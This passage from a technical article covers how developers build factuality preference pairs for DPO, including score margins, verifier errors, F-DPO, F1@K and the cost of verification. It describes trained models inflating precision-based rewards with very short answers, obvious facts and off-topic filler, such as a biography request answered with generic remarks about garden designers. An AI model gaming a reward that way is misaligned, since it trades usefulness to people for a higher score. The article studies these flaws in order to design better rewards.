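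2. Decide how likely a wrong label may be for the weakest pair kept, which sets z.
3. Calculate g for each pair, replacing 2/T with 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ when the answers have different numbers of claims. With the example verifier, answers with 12 and 40 claims need a gap of 0.20, although they average 26 claims.
4. Round up to a whole number of claims. With 25 claims, 0.17 is between four and five claims, so the pair needs a gap of five.
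5. Count the surviving prompts, separately for well-known and obscure subjects. If too few survive, sample more answers per prompt before lowering the threshold.
6. Have people check about 50 of the surviving pairs. With a threshold of 0.2, the example verifier should produce one or two flipped pairs in 50. If eight turn out to be flipped, the errors are probably systematic, and a higher threshold won't remove them.

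The next table shows the results for the thresholds under the assumptions used earlier for sampling and flip rates: ten answers, 25 independent claims each and 70% of claims true. The strict verifier accepts 60% of true claims and 2% of false ones. The table doesn't count a pair as flipped if its two answers are equally accurate.

| Rule | Pairs kept out of 45 | Flipped, example verifier | Flipped, strict verifier |
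|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal scores | about 40 | 17% | 24% |
| More than 0.1 apart | about 20 | 8% | 16% |
| At least 0.2 apart | about 8 | 3% | 10% |
| Widest gap only | 1 | 2% | 7% |

### What a threshold costs

The most obvious drawback of a threshold of 0.2 is that it discards about four fifths of the pairs with unequal scores. If the developer samples only four answers per prompt, about half of the prompts have no pair that far apart. With ten answers, about one prompt in 15 has none.

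The margin also changes which prompts the pairs come from. If the verifier makes no mistakes and half of the model's claims about a subject are true, ten answers of 25 claims each give about nine pairs with scores at least 0.2 apart. If 95% are true, they give about one such pair for every five prompts. The training data then come mostly from subjects on which the model's accuracy varies a lot between answers. This is partly desirable, because a model has little to learn from ten nearly perfect answers, but it leaves little training on subjects the model knows well. Keeping one pair per prompt evens this out, though even with a threshold of 0.1, about 28% of the prompts at 95% accuracy would have no pair that qualifies.

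Whatever the margin, the pairs also can't teach the model about errors it makes every time. If all ten biographies date *Mosses of the North* to 1938 instead of 1948, the mistake lowers every score equally and doesn't affect which answer wins.

Extreme scores are also partly luck. The verifier probably happened to accept the true claims in the highest-scoring answer and reject some in the lowest-scoring one. With the example verifier, the biographies that scored 0.88 and 0.56 have expected true precisions of about 0.83 and 0.61, so the expected gap is about 0.22 instead of 0.32. The order is still very likely right, but a developer who treats the measured gap as the size of the improvement will overestimate it.

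A second measurement can reveal some of this luck. *Less is More* (2025) proposes giving a pair low priority if any one of several reward measures shows a small gap. It compares gaps from an outside reward model with gaps in the probabilities that small trained models assign, and finds only a weak correlation between them. A factuality version could recheck the best and worst answers with another verifier or knowledge source and drop the pair if the gap disappears. This would mean rechecking two answers per prompt instead of ten.

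A wide score gap does not protect against biased verdicts. In the earlier example, the general biography averaged 0.725 and the more accurate, detailed one averaged 0.52, so the wrong label would often pass a threshold of 0.2. Raising the threshold removes random errors first, so systematic errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, choose pairs by how much the model still has to learn from them, measured as how far its current preference falls short of the gap between the outside scores. Selecting pairs this way gave better alignment than selecting by either measure alone, across several models and training objectives. With a noisy verifier, however, the rule would also favor pairs with flipped labels, because the model's preference also falls short when it correctly disagrees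 with the label.

### Margins inside the loss

Instead of discarding narrow pairs, a developer can keep them and change how strongly they train the model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) replaces the fixed label with a probability q that the preferred answer is really the better one. If M is the expression inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(M) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-M)$$

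This loss has the same form as conservative DPO, but with a separate q for each pair. It is lowest when M equals log(q/(1 − q)), so training stops pushing the answers apart once the model's confidence matches q. With the example verifier and 25 claims, a gap of one claim gives q ≈ 0.61 and a target M of 0.46. A gap of four claims gives 0.88 and 1.9, and a gap of eight gives 0.99 and 4.5. The paper applies this loss to the preferences of different kinds of people, not to factual claims.

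The loss can also require a larger separation for some pairs. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), the loss for Llama-2-Chat's reward model subtracted a margin that grew with how strongly people preferred one answer. The offset that Amini and colleagues added to DPO works the same way.

Chaduvula and colleagues use a simpler version in F-DPO, short for factuality-aware DPO, which needs only a label of factual or hallucinated for each answer. After swapping the pairs that prefer the less factual answer, a step they call label flipping, they add a factuality margin. If m is the log probability ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, each measured against the reference model, the loss becomes

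$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label, in which case the loss is ordinary DPO.

λ sets how much extra weight the mixed pairs get in training. F-DPO raises their starting weight in the update from one half, as in ordinary DPO, to σ(βλ). With β = 0.1, as in FLAME, that weight is 0.73 for λ = 10, 0.88 for λ = 20 and over 0.99 for λ = 50. Raising λ further barely changes the starting weight but keeps the weight near 1 for longer. This fits the F-DPO paper's results, in which λ = 20 already clearly beat standard DPO, values from 50 to 100 performed similarly, and values above 100 brought diminishing returns. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend 100.

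They built 45,000 pairs from an existing preference collection. GPT-4o mini labeled the answers without searching for evidence, and a language model wrote more bad answers by inserting two or three errors into good ones. In 20,000 pairs only the rejected answer was hallucinated, in 15,000 both answers were factual, and in 10,000 both were hallucinated. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

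| Model | Held-out prompts, untrained | Standard DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, untrained | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
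| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |

On held-out prompts from the same collection, F-DPO beat standard DPO on all seven models and beat the untrained model on six. On Qwen2.5 14B, label flipping alone lowered the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%. On Gemma 2 9B, standard DPO with flipped labels did slightly better than full F-DPO.

The rates on AlpacaEval, which has different prompts, were already low and barely changed, and Qwen3 8B's rate rose. The gain outside the training data was clearer on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on questions with one correct option rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

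The large gains on the held-out prompts should be treated with caution because GPT-4o mini both labeled the training data and scored the results. Its scores also mixed factuality with other qualities. In one published example, an answer that went along with a request to crack an agency's encryption scored 1 for factuality, partly because it encouraged something illegal, while a refusal scored 9. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better refusals rather than fewer false statements. Chaduvula and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o mini's scores and human ratings on a sample.

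Binary labels also fit long answers poorly. Their labeling prompt marks an answer as hallucinated if it contains any unsupported claim, and each of the ten Ellquist biographies has at least three. All ten would get the same label, so Δh would be 0 for every pair and F-DPO would reduce to standard DPO. A cutoff of 0.75 would create 25 pairs with different labels, but it would give the full margin to a pair scoring 0.76 and 0.72, which differ by one claim, and no margin to a pair scoring 0.88 and 0.76, which differ by three.

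Precision scores allow a margin that grows with the gap between the two scores, as in Amini and colleagues' loss. The developer could base the margin on the expected true gap, (u + v − 1)g. With the example verifier, a one-claim difference would then count as 0.03 and the widest gap as 0.22.

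## What ranking by precision rewards besides accuracy

Ranking by precision can favor the worse answer even with a perfect verifier and a wide margin, because precision ignores omissions. The single true sentence "Ragna Ellquist was a botanist" scores 1.0, while a biography with 45 true claims out of 50 scores 0.9 and becomes the rejected answer. DPO then makes the single sentence more probable and the biography's 45 true claims less probable.

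Raising the minimum margin doesn't stop the single sentence from being preferred, since it scores 0.3 higher than a biography with 35 true claims out of 50. Verifier errors don't prevent this either. If the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the single sentence, with its one true claim, gets a perfect score 90% of the time, while the biography with 45 true claims out of 50 averages 0.83.

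Ranking by precision also rewards milder forms of brevity. Suppose a model can make ten claims about Ellquist, five with a 95% chance of being true and five with a 70% chance. If it makes all ten, its expected precision is 0.825. Leaving out the five less certain claims raises this to 0.95, but removes an average of 3.5 true claims along with 1.5 false ones.

When Amatya and colleagues retrained FAITH, a method that trains on short answers to factual questions, their version averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. It still had the highest precision of the six models they compared, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained one.

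Many of the model's answers to general factual instructions contained no claims, so their precision was undefined (0/0). The model's average precision was 0.101 when those answers counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out. A labeling program also needs a rule for answers with no claims.

### True claims that don't answer the prompt

Suppose a biography of Ellquist has six supported claims out of eight, for a precision of 0.75. Adding eight true but general statements about mosses raises the precision to 14/16, or 0.875. Correcting one of the two errors instead would raise it by the same amount, to 7/8.

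Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments with online reinforcement learning. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes is, it answered that he is an immigration attorney, then offered more information on immigration law and listed many correct facts about it. They point out that a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and score very high on both accuracy and detail.

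Stating obvious facts also raises precision. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write biographies full of such facts, for example that a footballer is a professional player and belongs to a squad. Mistral 7B's FActScore rose from 54.0% for ordinary biographies to 83.0%, and a version trained to rephrase the same few facts reached 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% when trained on obvious facts. These results show that the score is easy to inflate, but not how often ordinary preference training inflates it.

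### Matching the lengths of the two answers

A more accurate answer is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so DPO can learn to prefer short answers in general. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues required the chosen answer's length to be within 10% of the rejected answer's:

$$\left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1$$

They used such pairs to train Llama-3.1 8B, after supervised fine-tuning on its own highest-precision answers. The table gives averages over six sets of factual prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

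| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 23.5 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After DPO on length-matched pairs | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8% |

Length matching worked, since the DPO model made slightly more supported claims than the original. But GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers in more than six out of ten comparisons. The drop in preference was largest on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult prompts, where the DPO model's win rate was 30.1% even though precision rose from 22.2 to 50.9 and the number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 16.4. DPO supplies no new facts about difficult subjects, so many of the extra claims were probably easier and less relevant. Length matching doesn't prevent this, because a general statement can be as long as a specific one.

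The side effect isn't always this large. Chen, Asai and colleagues also matched lengths in the pairs for their DPO baseline, and training on those pairs barely lowered Qwen3-8B's helpfulness. But that training reduced errors by much less, and they compared the model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a fixed baseline, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### F1@K and the choice of K

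Instead of restricting the pairs, a developer can change the score to count detail. F1@K combines precision with a form of recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

With K = 20, the single sentence about Ellquist scores 0.095 and the biography with 45 true claims out of 50 scores 0.947.

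K has no natural value. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers to a set of prompts, whereas *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. If the typical answer has 12 supported claims out of 28, K is 28 under the first definition and the answer scores 0.43. Under the second, K is 12 and the same answer scores 0.60.

The choice of K in F1@K can reverse which answer in a pair is preferred. Suppose Answer G has nine supported claims out of ten and Answer H has 18 out of 25. With K = 10, G scores higher, 0.90 to 0.84. With K = 20, H scores higher, 0.80 to 0.60.

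A median also depends on which models are compared. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with values of K from 5 to 29, taken from different groups of models, and the untrained model's F1@K ranged from 0.442 down to 0.331. The methods stayed in the same order on these averages, but the only significant gain on biographies other than FAITH's was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23. Chen and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the cap in Song and colleagues' formula prevents that.

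Less obviously, F1@K can reward guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

so another claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported exceeds S/(T + K), which is half the current score. With K = 20, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 28 scores 0.50, and any claim with more than a 25% chance of support helps it. An answer with 16 out of 40 scores 0.53 and wins, although eight of its 12 additional claims are unsupported. Once S reaches K, more claims help only if they are more likely to be supported than the answer's current precision.

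### Smoothed precision and a bonus for detail

Chen and colleagues' reward for online reinforcement learning needs no K:

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

The first term is precision with one added to the denominator. The second, weighted by λ, is a bonus for supported claims. In the third, weighted by μ, J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

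Dividing the number of supported claims S by 1 + T, where T is the total number of claims, avoids division by zero and penalizes very short answers, since S/(1 + T) equals the precision P times T/(1 + T). An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores only 0.5. The penalty shrinks quickly as the number of claims grows. An answer with eight claims, all supported, scores 8/9 = 0.889, which is still higher than the 45/51 = 0.882 for an answer with 45 of 50 claims supported.

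With the bonus, an answer can raise its expected score by adding less certain claims. If an answer has 20 supported claims out of 25, adding another raises the expected value of S/(1 + T) alone only if that claim has more than a 77% chance of support. The bonus lowers this threshold to about 68% with λ = 0.1, but only to 76% with λ = 0.01.

The next table gives these scores for three biographies. The padded one has the same counts as the detailed one, but 30 of its 45 supported claims are filler.

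| Score | Single sentence (1 of 1) | Detailed (45 of 50) | Padded (45 of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1@K, K = 20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| S/(1 + T) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| S/(1 + T) + 0.1 log(1 + S) | 0.57 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Precision without filler | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

No formula based only on S and T can distinguish the detailed biography from the padded one. Removing the filler separates them, but the single sentence then ranks first again.

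### Chen and colleagues' online results

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B with several versions of their reward, after the same supervised fine-tuning used before DPO. The table again gives averages over the six prompt sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
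| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers less useful, though not less detailed. Adding the detail term improved the scores on both factual measures but lowered the win rate. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

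The detail term may not explain all of that change. With λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The table has one result per reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Adding a relevance term instead kept most of the gain in precision and raised the win rate above 50%. To judge relevance, the original model writes its own answer to the prompt and then decides which of the two answers is better. It is told to ignore length and not to check facts. GPT-4o did the final evaluation, so the trained model was not trained on the preferences of the judge that evaluated it.

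*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports the opposite effect for detail. On LongFact prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model trained online on precision won only 29.6% of comparisons with the model before this training. Adding a reward term for the number of claims raised the win rate to 70.3% and lowered precision only from 0.780 to 0.757. The judge, GPT-4.1, ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so extra claims could improve an answer's ranking, whereas Chen and colleagues' judge compared how well the answers followed the user's instructions.

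### Filler in a retrained version

Amatya and colleagues retrained Chen and colleagues' method with the relevance term and found filler claims in 36% of its biographies, which they blame on the term's small weight. The judge preferred the trained model's answers in about a third of cases, which added about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

The clearest examples come from an earlier run that left out the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it wasn't sure it had any information about him. It then said that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named Gertrude Jekyll, Russell Page and Piet Oudolf as well-known ones. This answer scored 0.93 on S/(1 + T). Asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

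The relevance term would not have changed the ranking of such answers, because with μ = 0.1 it adds at most 0.1 to the reward. An on-topic biography with the untrained model's average precision of about 0.35 would receive at most about 0.45, less than half the reward for the digression about garden designers.

But 36% was at the low end for the retrained methods that wrote long answers, which had filler in 36% to 46% of their biographies. Removing irrelevant claims took away 1.1 of this method's 10.1 supported claims per biography, compared with 1.4 of 12.0 for the untrained model. Filler was therefore common before training, and this comparison doesn't show that the reward increased it.

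The retraining also ran for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and adjusted a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The runs with and without the relevance term scored within two points of each other, but runs this short may not have given either reward time to take effect. The small difference therefore doesn't refute the 54.4% win rate.

### Removing filler before scoring

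Another approach is to have a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt and drop the irrelevant ones. When Amatya and colleagues did this, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual instructions for the models that wrote long answers.

The filter often removes relevant claims. Where both human annotators agreed, it was correct on about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, which should have made its removals look more accurate. SAFE's relevance check had a similar weakness in an earlier test by Song and colleagues. If the wrongly removed claims are true about as often as the rest, precision changes little but the count of supported claims falls, so the error matters more for scores that also measure detail.

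Jiang and colleagues designed CORE to remove repeated and obvious claims. It works between extraction and verification:

1. The developer lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous" for biographies.
2. A small model estimates how likely each extracted claim is, given those statements. The less likely the claim, the greater its weight.
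3. Another model checks which claims imply one another. "Ellquist was a Swedish botanist" implies "Ellquist was a botanist", so only one of them can stay.
4. An optimization program picks the compatible set of claims with the greatest total weight, and the verifier checks only those.

With CORE, the FActScore of Mistral's ordinary biographies fell only from 54.0% to 49.6%. The score for the biographies full of obvious facts fell from 83.0% to 36.2%, and GPT-2's score fell from 82.2% to 0.7%. The result depends on the two small models, and Jiang and colleagues caution that CORE won't prevent every way of inflating the score. They used it to evaluate answers, not to label pairs. The single sentence about Ellquist would keep its perfect score if the verifier checked its one claim.

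### Replacing K with a checklist

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* measures detail against a separate list of facts for each prompt. To build the list, the model answers the prompt eight times and a verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia. The developers then remove duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this left an average of about 11 facts per prompt. An answer earns credit for the share of the list that it states correctly, and a smaller model estimates how likely the answer's claims are to be true.

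Because the list is specific to the prompt, general remarks about garden designers would earn no coverage credit unless they were on it. But the list contains only facts that the model produced in those eight answers and that Wikipedia supported, so it misses some true and relevant facts, which earn no coverage credit either.

The study tried this score on offline pairs as well. The win rates compare each trained model with its starting point on LongFact prompts.

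| DPO pairs ranked by | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO (starting point) | 0.760 | |
| FActScore | 0.765 | 47.2% |
| Checklist and estimated truth | 0.779 | 56.9% |

Both parts of the score were necessary in online training. Training the pretrained model on the truth estimate alone raised its precision from 0.685 to 0.793, but the model won only 36.8% of comparisons. With the checklist alone, it won 95.0%, but its precision fell to 0.672. With both, it won 94.6% and had a precision of 0.704.

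### A filter for offline pairs

A developer can keep ranking by precision but also require the chosen answer to have at least as many supported, relevant claims as the rejected one. This distinguishes leaving out false claims from leaving out true ones. An answer with 45 supported claims out of 45 would still beat one with 45 out of 50, but a one-sentence answer would not. Since the verifier makes mistakes, the developer could let the chosen answer have one or two fewer of these claims than the rejected one.

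This rule is untested and will leave fewer pairs, but it is easy to apply to stored verdicts once a model has labeled the claims for relevance. The developer can also compare the average number of supported, relevant claims in all the chosen answers with the average in all the rejected ones. If the chosen answers average fewer, DPO is likely to teach the model to leave out true information.

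## What verification costs and cheaper ways to do it

Once a developer has stored the verdicts, trying another scoring or pairing rule costs almost nothing. The expensive part is producing the verdicts. The number of model calls and searches this takes is

$$N \times n \times \big(E + T\,(R + V)\big)$$

where N is the number of prompts, n the answers per prompt, E the extraction calls per answer, T the claims per answer, and R and V the searches and verifier calls per claim.

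VeriScore makes one extraction call per sentence, then one search and one verifier call per claim. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained Llama-3.1 8B's biographies averaged 13.6 sentences and 27.6 claims. An answer with 14 sentences and 27 claims takes 14 + 27 × 2 = 68 steps. Chen and colleagues used ten answers to each of 4,000 prompts for their pairs, which at that length would take 2.72 million steps, including 1.08 million searches and as many verifier calls. They also scored ten answers to each of 3,000 other prompts for supervised fine-tuning, which would add 75% more steps.

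SAFE uses up to five searches and eight model calls for one relevant claim, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

The original VeriScore needs about two minutes per answer, mainly because it runs its steps one after another. At that speed, 40,000 answers would take about 1,330 hours, or nearly eight weeks.

### What a million claims cost

VeriScore pays a service called Serper for Google results. Toolradar's *Serper Pricing 2026* lists 50,000 searches for $50, 500,000 for $375 and 12.5 million for $3,750. The 1.08 million searches would therefore cost $850, for two packs of 500,000 and two of 50,000. CostBench's *All Serper Plans & Pricing*, which last checked the prices in September 2026, gives the same range of $0.30 to $1.00 per thousand searches. The smallest plan allows 50 searches per second, so the searches alone would take six hours at that rate.

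Other services can cost several times as much. *SERP API pricing, 2026*, from the competing search service Searlo, lists SerpAPI at $3.75 per thousand searches for a million searches a month and Tavily at $8.00. Google's own search API costs $5.00 per thousand, but it allows only 10,000 searches a day, no longer accepts new customers and shuts down on January 1, 2027.

The language model's cost depends on how much text it processes. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* measured this on 50 answers, using a 14-billion-parameter model for both extraction and verification. The last row shows the study's own reward, which uses a checklist and a small truth model.

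| Method, per answer | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written | Time, one call at a time | Time, up to 100 calls at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | 55,666 | 5,702 | 198 s | 10.6 s |
| VeriScore | 33 | 335,910 | 3,443 | 235 s | 10.9 s |
| Checklist and truth model | 0 | 1,458 | 855 | 57 s | 2.0 s |

VeriScore used about 10,300 input tokens per claim, probably because each call repeats the instructions, worked examples and search results. FActScore used only about 1,100. At VeriScore's rate, checking 1.08 million claims would take about 11 billion input tokens, which would cost about $1,100 at ten cents per million. Input tokens cost more than searches once their price exceeds about eight cents per million, so shortening the verifier's prompt can save more money than cutting searches.

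At $1 per million input tokens, reading and searching together would cost about $12,000, compared with about $160,000 for checking by hand.

### Running the steps in parallel

Most of VeriScore's steps don't depend on one another, so Chen and colleagues send all the sentences of an answer to the extractor at once, then run all the searches together, then all the verifications. This cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. Even processed one at a time, 40,000 answers would take at most 56 hours.

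That speed required eight copies of Llama-3.3 70B on 32 H100 GPUs, so those 56 hours could use up to 1,800 GPU-hours. During online reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues used 32 of their 72 GPUs for verification and the other 40 to train the model and generate its answers.

Total GPU-hours are a better measure of the compute needed to label a fixed set of pairs than time per answer, because the same GPUs can work on many answers at once. In the offline preparation for its 14-billion-parameter model, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* verified about 693,000 claims against a local copy of Wikipedia. Together with sampling the answers and training two small models, this took about 20 hours on four H100s, or 80 GPU-hours. At that rate, 1.08 million claims would take about 125 GPU-hours. Amatya and colleagues report about 140 GPU-hours for training all five methods in their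 common comparison, so verification can take about as much GPU time as training.

Running the same calls in parallel doesn't make the verdicts less accurate. But Chen and colleagues also replaced VeriScore's models with the 70B model, which can change the verdicts. Their DPO model still showed a gain in precision when scored with the original VeriScore.

### One model that extracts and verifies

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate extraction and verification calls with a single one. The system searches for each sentence of the answer instead of each claim and joins the results into one text of about 4,000 tokens. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B reads this text with the answer and lists claims, each marked as supported or unsupported. It was trained on about 9,000 answers labeled by VeriScore.

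| Average time per answer | Search | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 21.4 s | 83.0 s | 104.4 s |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 s | 9.5 s | 23.0 s |

These times imply a 4.5-fold speed-up, but the paper reports 6.6, possibly because Rajendhran and colleagues averaged the speed-ups of individual answers instead of dividing the average times. The lower figure is the right one for estimating a whole job. Checking 40,000 answers one after another would take about 256 hours instead of 1,160, and would need 560,000 searches instead of 1.08 million.

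The faster system gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of claims, gave a different verdict on 17.6% and missed 15%. Its scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. Searching by sentence accounts for part of the difference, since the correlation was 0.87 on a test set where the model read evidence retrieved for each claim.

Even the 0.80 correlation probably overstates how well the system would rank answers to one prompt. The test pooled answers to many prompts, which differ more in quality than ten answers to the same prompt do. If scores within a prompt vary half as much as in the whole test, while the disagreements between the two systems stay as large, the correlation falls to about 0.55. For normally distributed scores, the two systems would then order a random pair differently 31% of the time instead of 20%. The scores also increase with the number of claims,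 so agreement on length may have raised the correlation.

A manual review of 401 claims from 21 answers found no invented claims, but 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong. About three quarters of these errors were claims wrongly accepted. The model missed claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of those it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. This could bias preference pairs, because an error near the start of a long answer might not count against it.

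Prompting a larger model to do both jobs at once worked much worse. With three worked examples, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore, and it found no claims in 29% of the answers. Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a version that outputs only a score, which would have needed even less compute. They dropped it because its accuracy was 75% on its training data but 45% on new data.

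### Grouping claims and searching less

A biography may contain five claims about the same award, and a pipeline that searches for each one retrieves many of the same pages. Zheng and colleagues found that between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that existing pipelines retrieved for an answer were repeats. They trained a single model, EAVer, to plan the searches itself:

1. The model lists the claims in an answer, groups those about the same person, place or event, and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low.
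2. If it has high confidence in every claim of a group, it gives the verdicts without searching.
3. Otherwise it runs a focused search for the group and writes a short note on what the results show.
4. It uses the note for all the claims in the group, and the note stays in view for later groups.

The training data was 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels. The table compares the resulting system with others, most of which ran with GPT-4.1. In the table, *b* is the share of unsupported claims that a system accepted, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

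| System | Searches per answer | b, VeriScore's labels | b, human labels | Macro F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 62.1 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 65.0 |
| EAVer, Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 0 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 72.2 |

EAVer used about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore and had the highest macro F1 in both tests. At that rate, 40,000 answers would need about 126,000 searches, or roughly $125 at the highest Serper price. The human-labeled test is more informative because VeriScore made the labels in the other. The scores cover only claims worded similarly to a labeled claim, so they leave out part of the output of a system that splits answers into claims differently.

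The savings did not lower accuracy in this test. Without grouping, macro F1 fell from 74.1 to 71.8 and searches rose from 4.1 to 6.4 per answer. Without the notes, *b* rose from 0.36 to 0.40. Removing the confidence rule raised searches to 7.7 and lowered macro F1 to 72.2.

Skipping searches is riskier for labeling than for evaluation. When EAVer had high confidence in a claim, it was still wrong 15% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter verifier probably shares many misconceptions with the similar model that a developer wants to tune. It would then accept false claims that the tuned model also tends to make, and DPO would reinforce them. A developer can test for this by searching for evidence on a few hundred of the claims that the verifier accepted from memory.

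*FaStFact* (Wan, 2025) is also designed for faster checking, but with fuller evidence. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), it extracts claims from chunks of text and uses a confidence check to avoid unnecessary searches. For the remaining claims, it reads documents from crawled web pages, which helps when search snippets leave out the deciding passage.

### Sharing evidence among answers to one prompt

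A developer can also search once per prompt and reuse the results to check every answer, as FLAME and Binary RAR do. With 4,000 prompts, this cuts the number of searches from 1.08 million to 4,000, but true claims that the retrieved passages don't cover, like the one about the *Coffee Cantata*, look unsupported.

A less drastic option is to check each distinct claim only once. If ten sampled answers contain 25 claims each, and 15 of those claims appear in every answer while the other ten are always different, there are 115 distinct claims instead of 250. This saves 54% of the searches and verifier calls, and guarantees that a shared claim gets the same verdict in both answers of a pair. The method requires matching claims that differ only in wording, and a careless match could merge "published in 1938" with "published in 1948".

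### Smaller verifiers

A small fine-tuned model can replace a commercial one. Song and colleagues trained two open-weight models on GPT-4 and GPT-4o outputs so that VeriScore can run without paying for either, and Chen and colleagues ran both open-weight models on one GPU for their final tests. Rajendhran and colleagues mention MiniCheck, a small model from 2024 that needs no claim extraction because it checks whole sentences. But whole sentences can be too coarse to rank two answers, as the Moynahan biographies showed. FLAME's Llama 7B verifier did about as well as a 70B model, so a larger model doesn't always rank answers better.

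A developer can also combine a small and a large verifier. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which checks reports by research agents, first runs a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. If that model is more than 99% confident that a passage supports the claim, its verdict is final. A large model judges the remaining claims, so each claim the small model settles saves a call to the large one.

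The large model, however, rechecks the small model's rejections but not its confident acceptances. The combined system therefore accepts every false claim that the large model would accept, plus any others that the small model confidently accepts. Its *b* can't be lower than the large model's, so it works better with a strict large verifier than a lenient one.

### Checklists and a truth model prepared in advance

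*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does all its retrieval before reinforcement learning starts, while building the checklists and training the truth model described earlier. The truth model correctly judged 83% of 3,000 test claims, half of which were true.

During online training, scoring answers with these tools took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. Including generation and updates, a step took 212 seconds instead of 1,141, so the time saved makes up for the 20 hours of preparation after about 78 steps. Two passes over the study's 13,230 prompts take about 410 steps and save roughly 107 hours, or 87 after subtracting the preparation.

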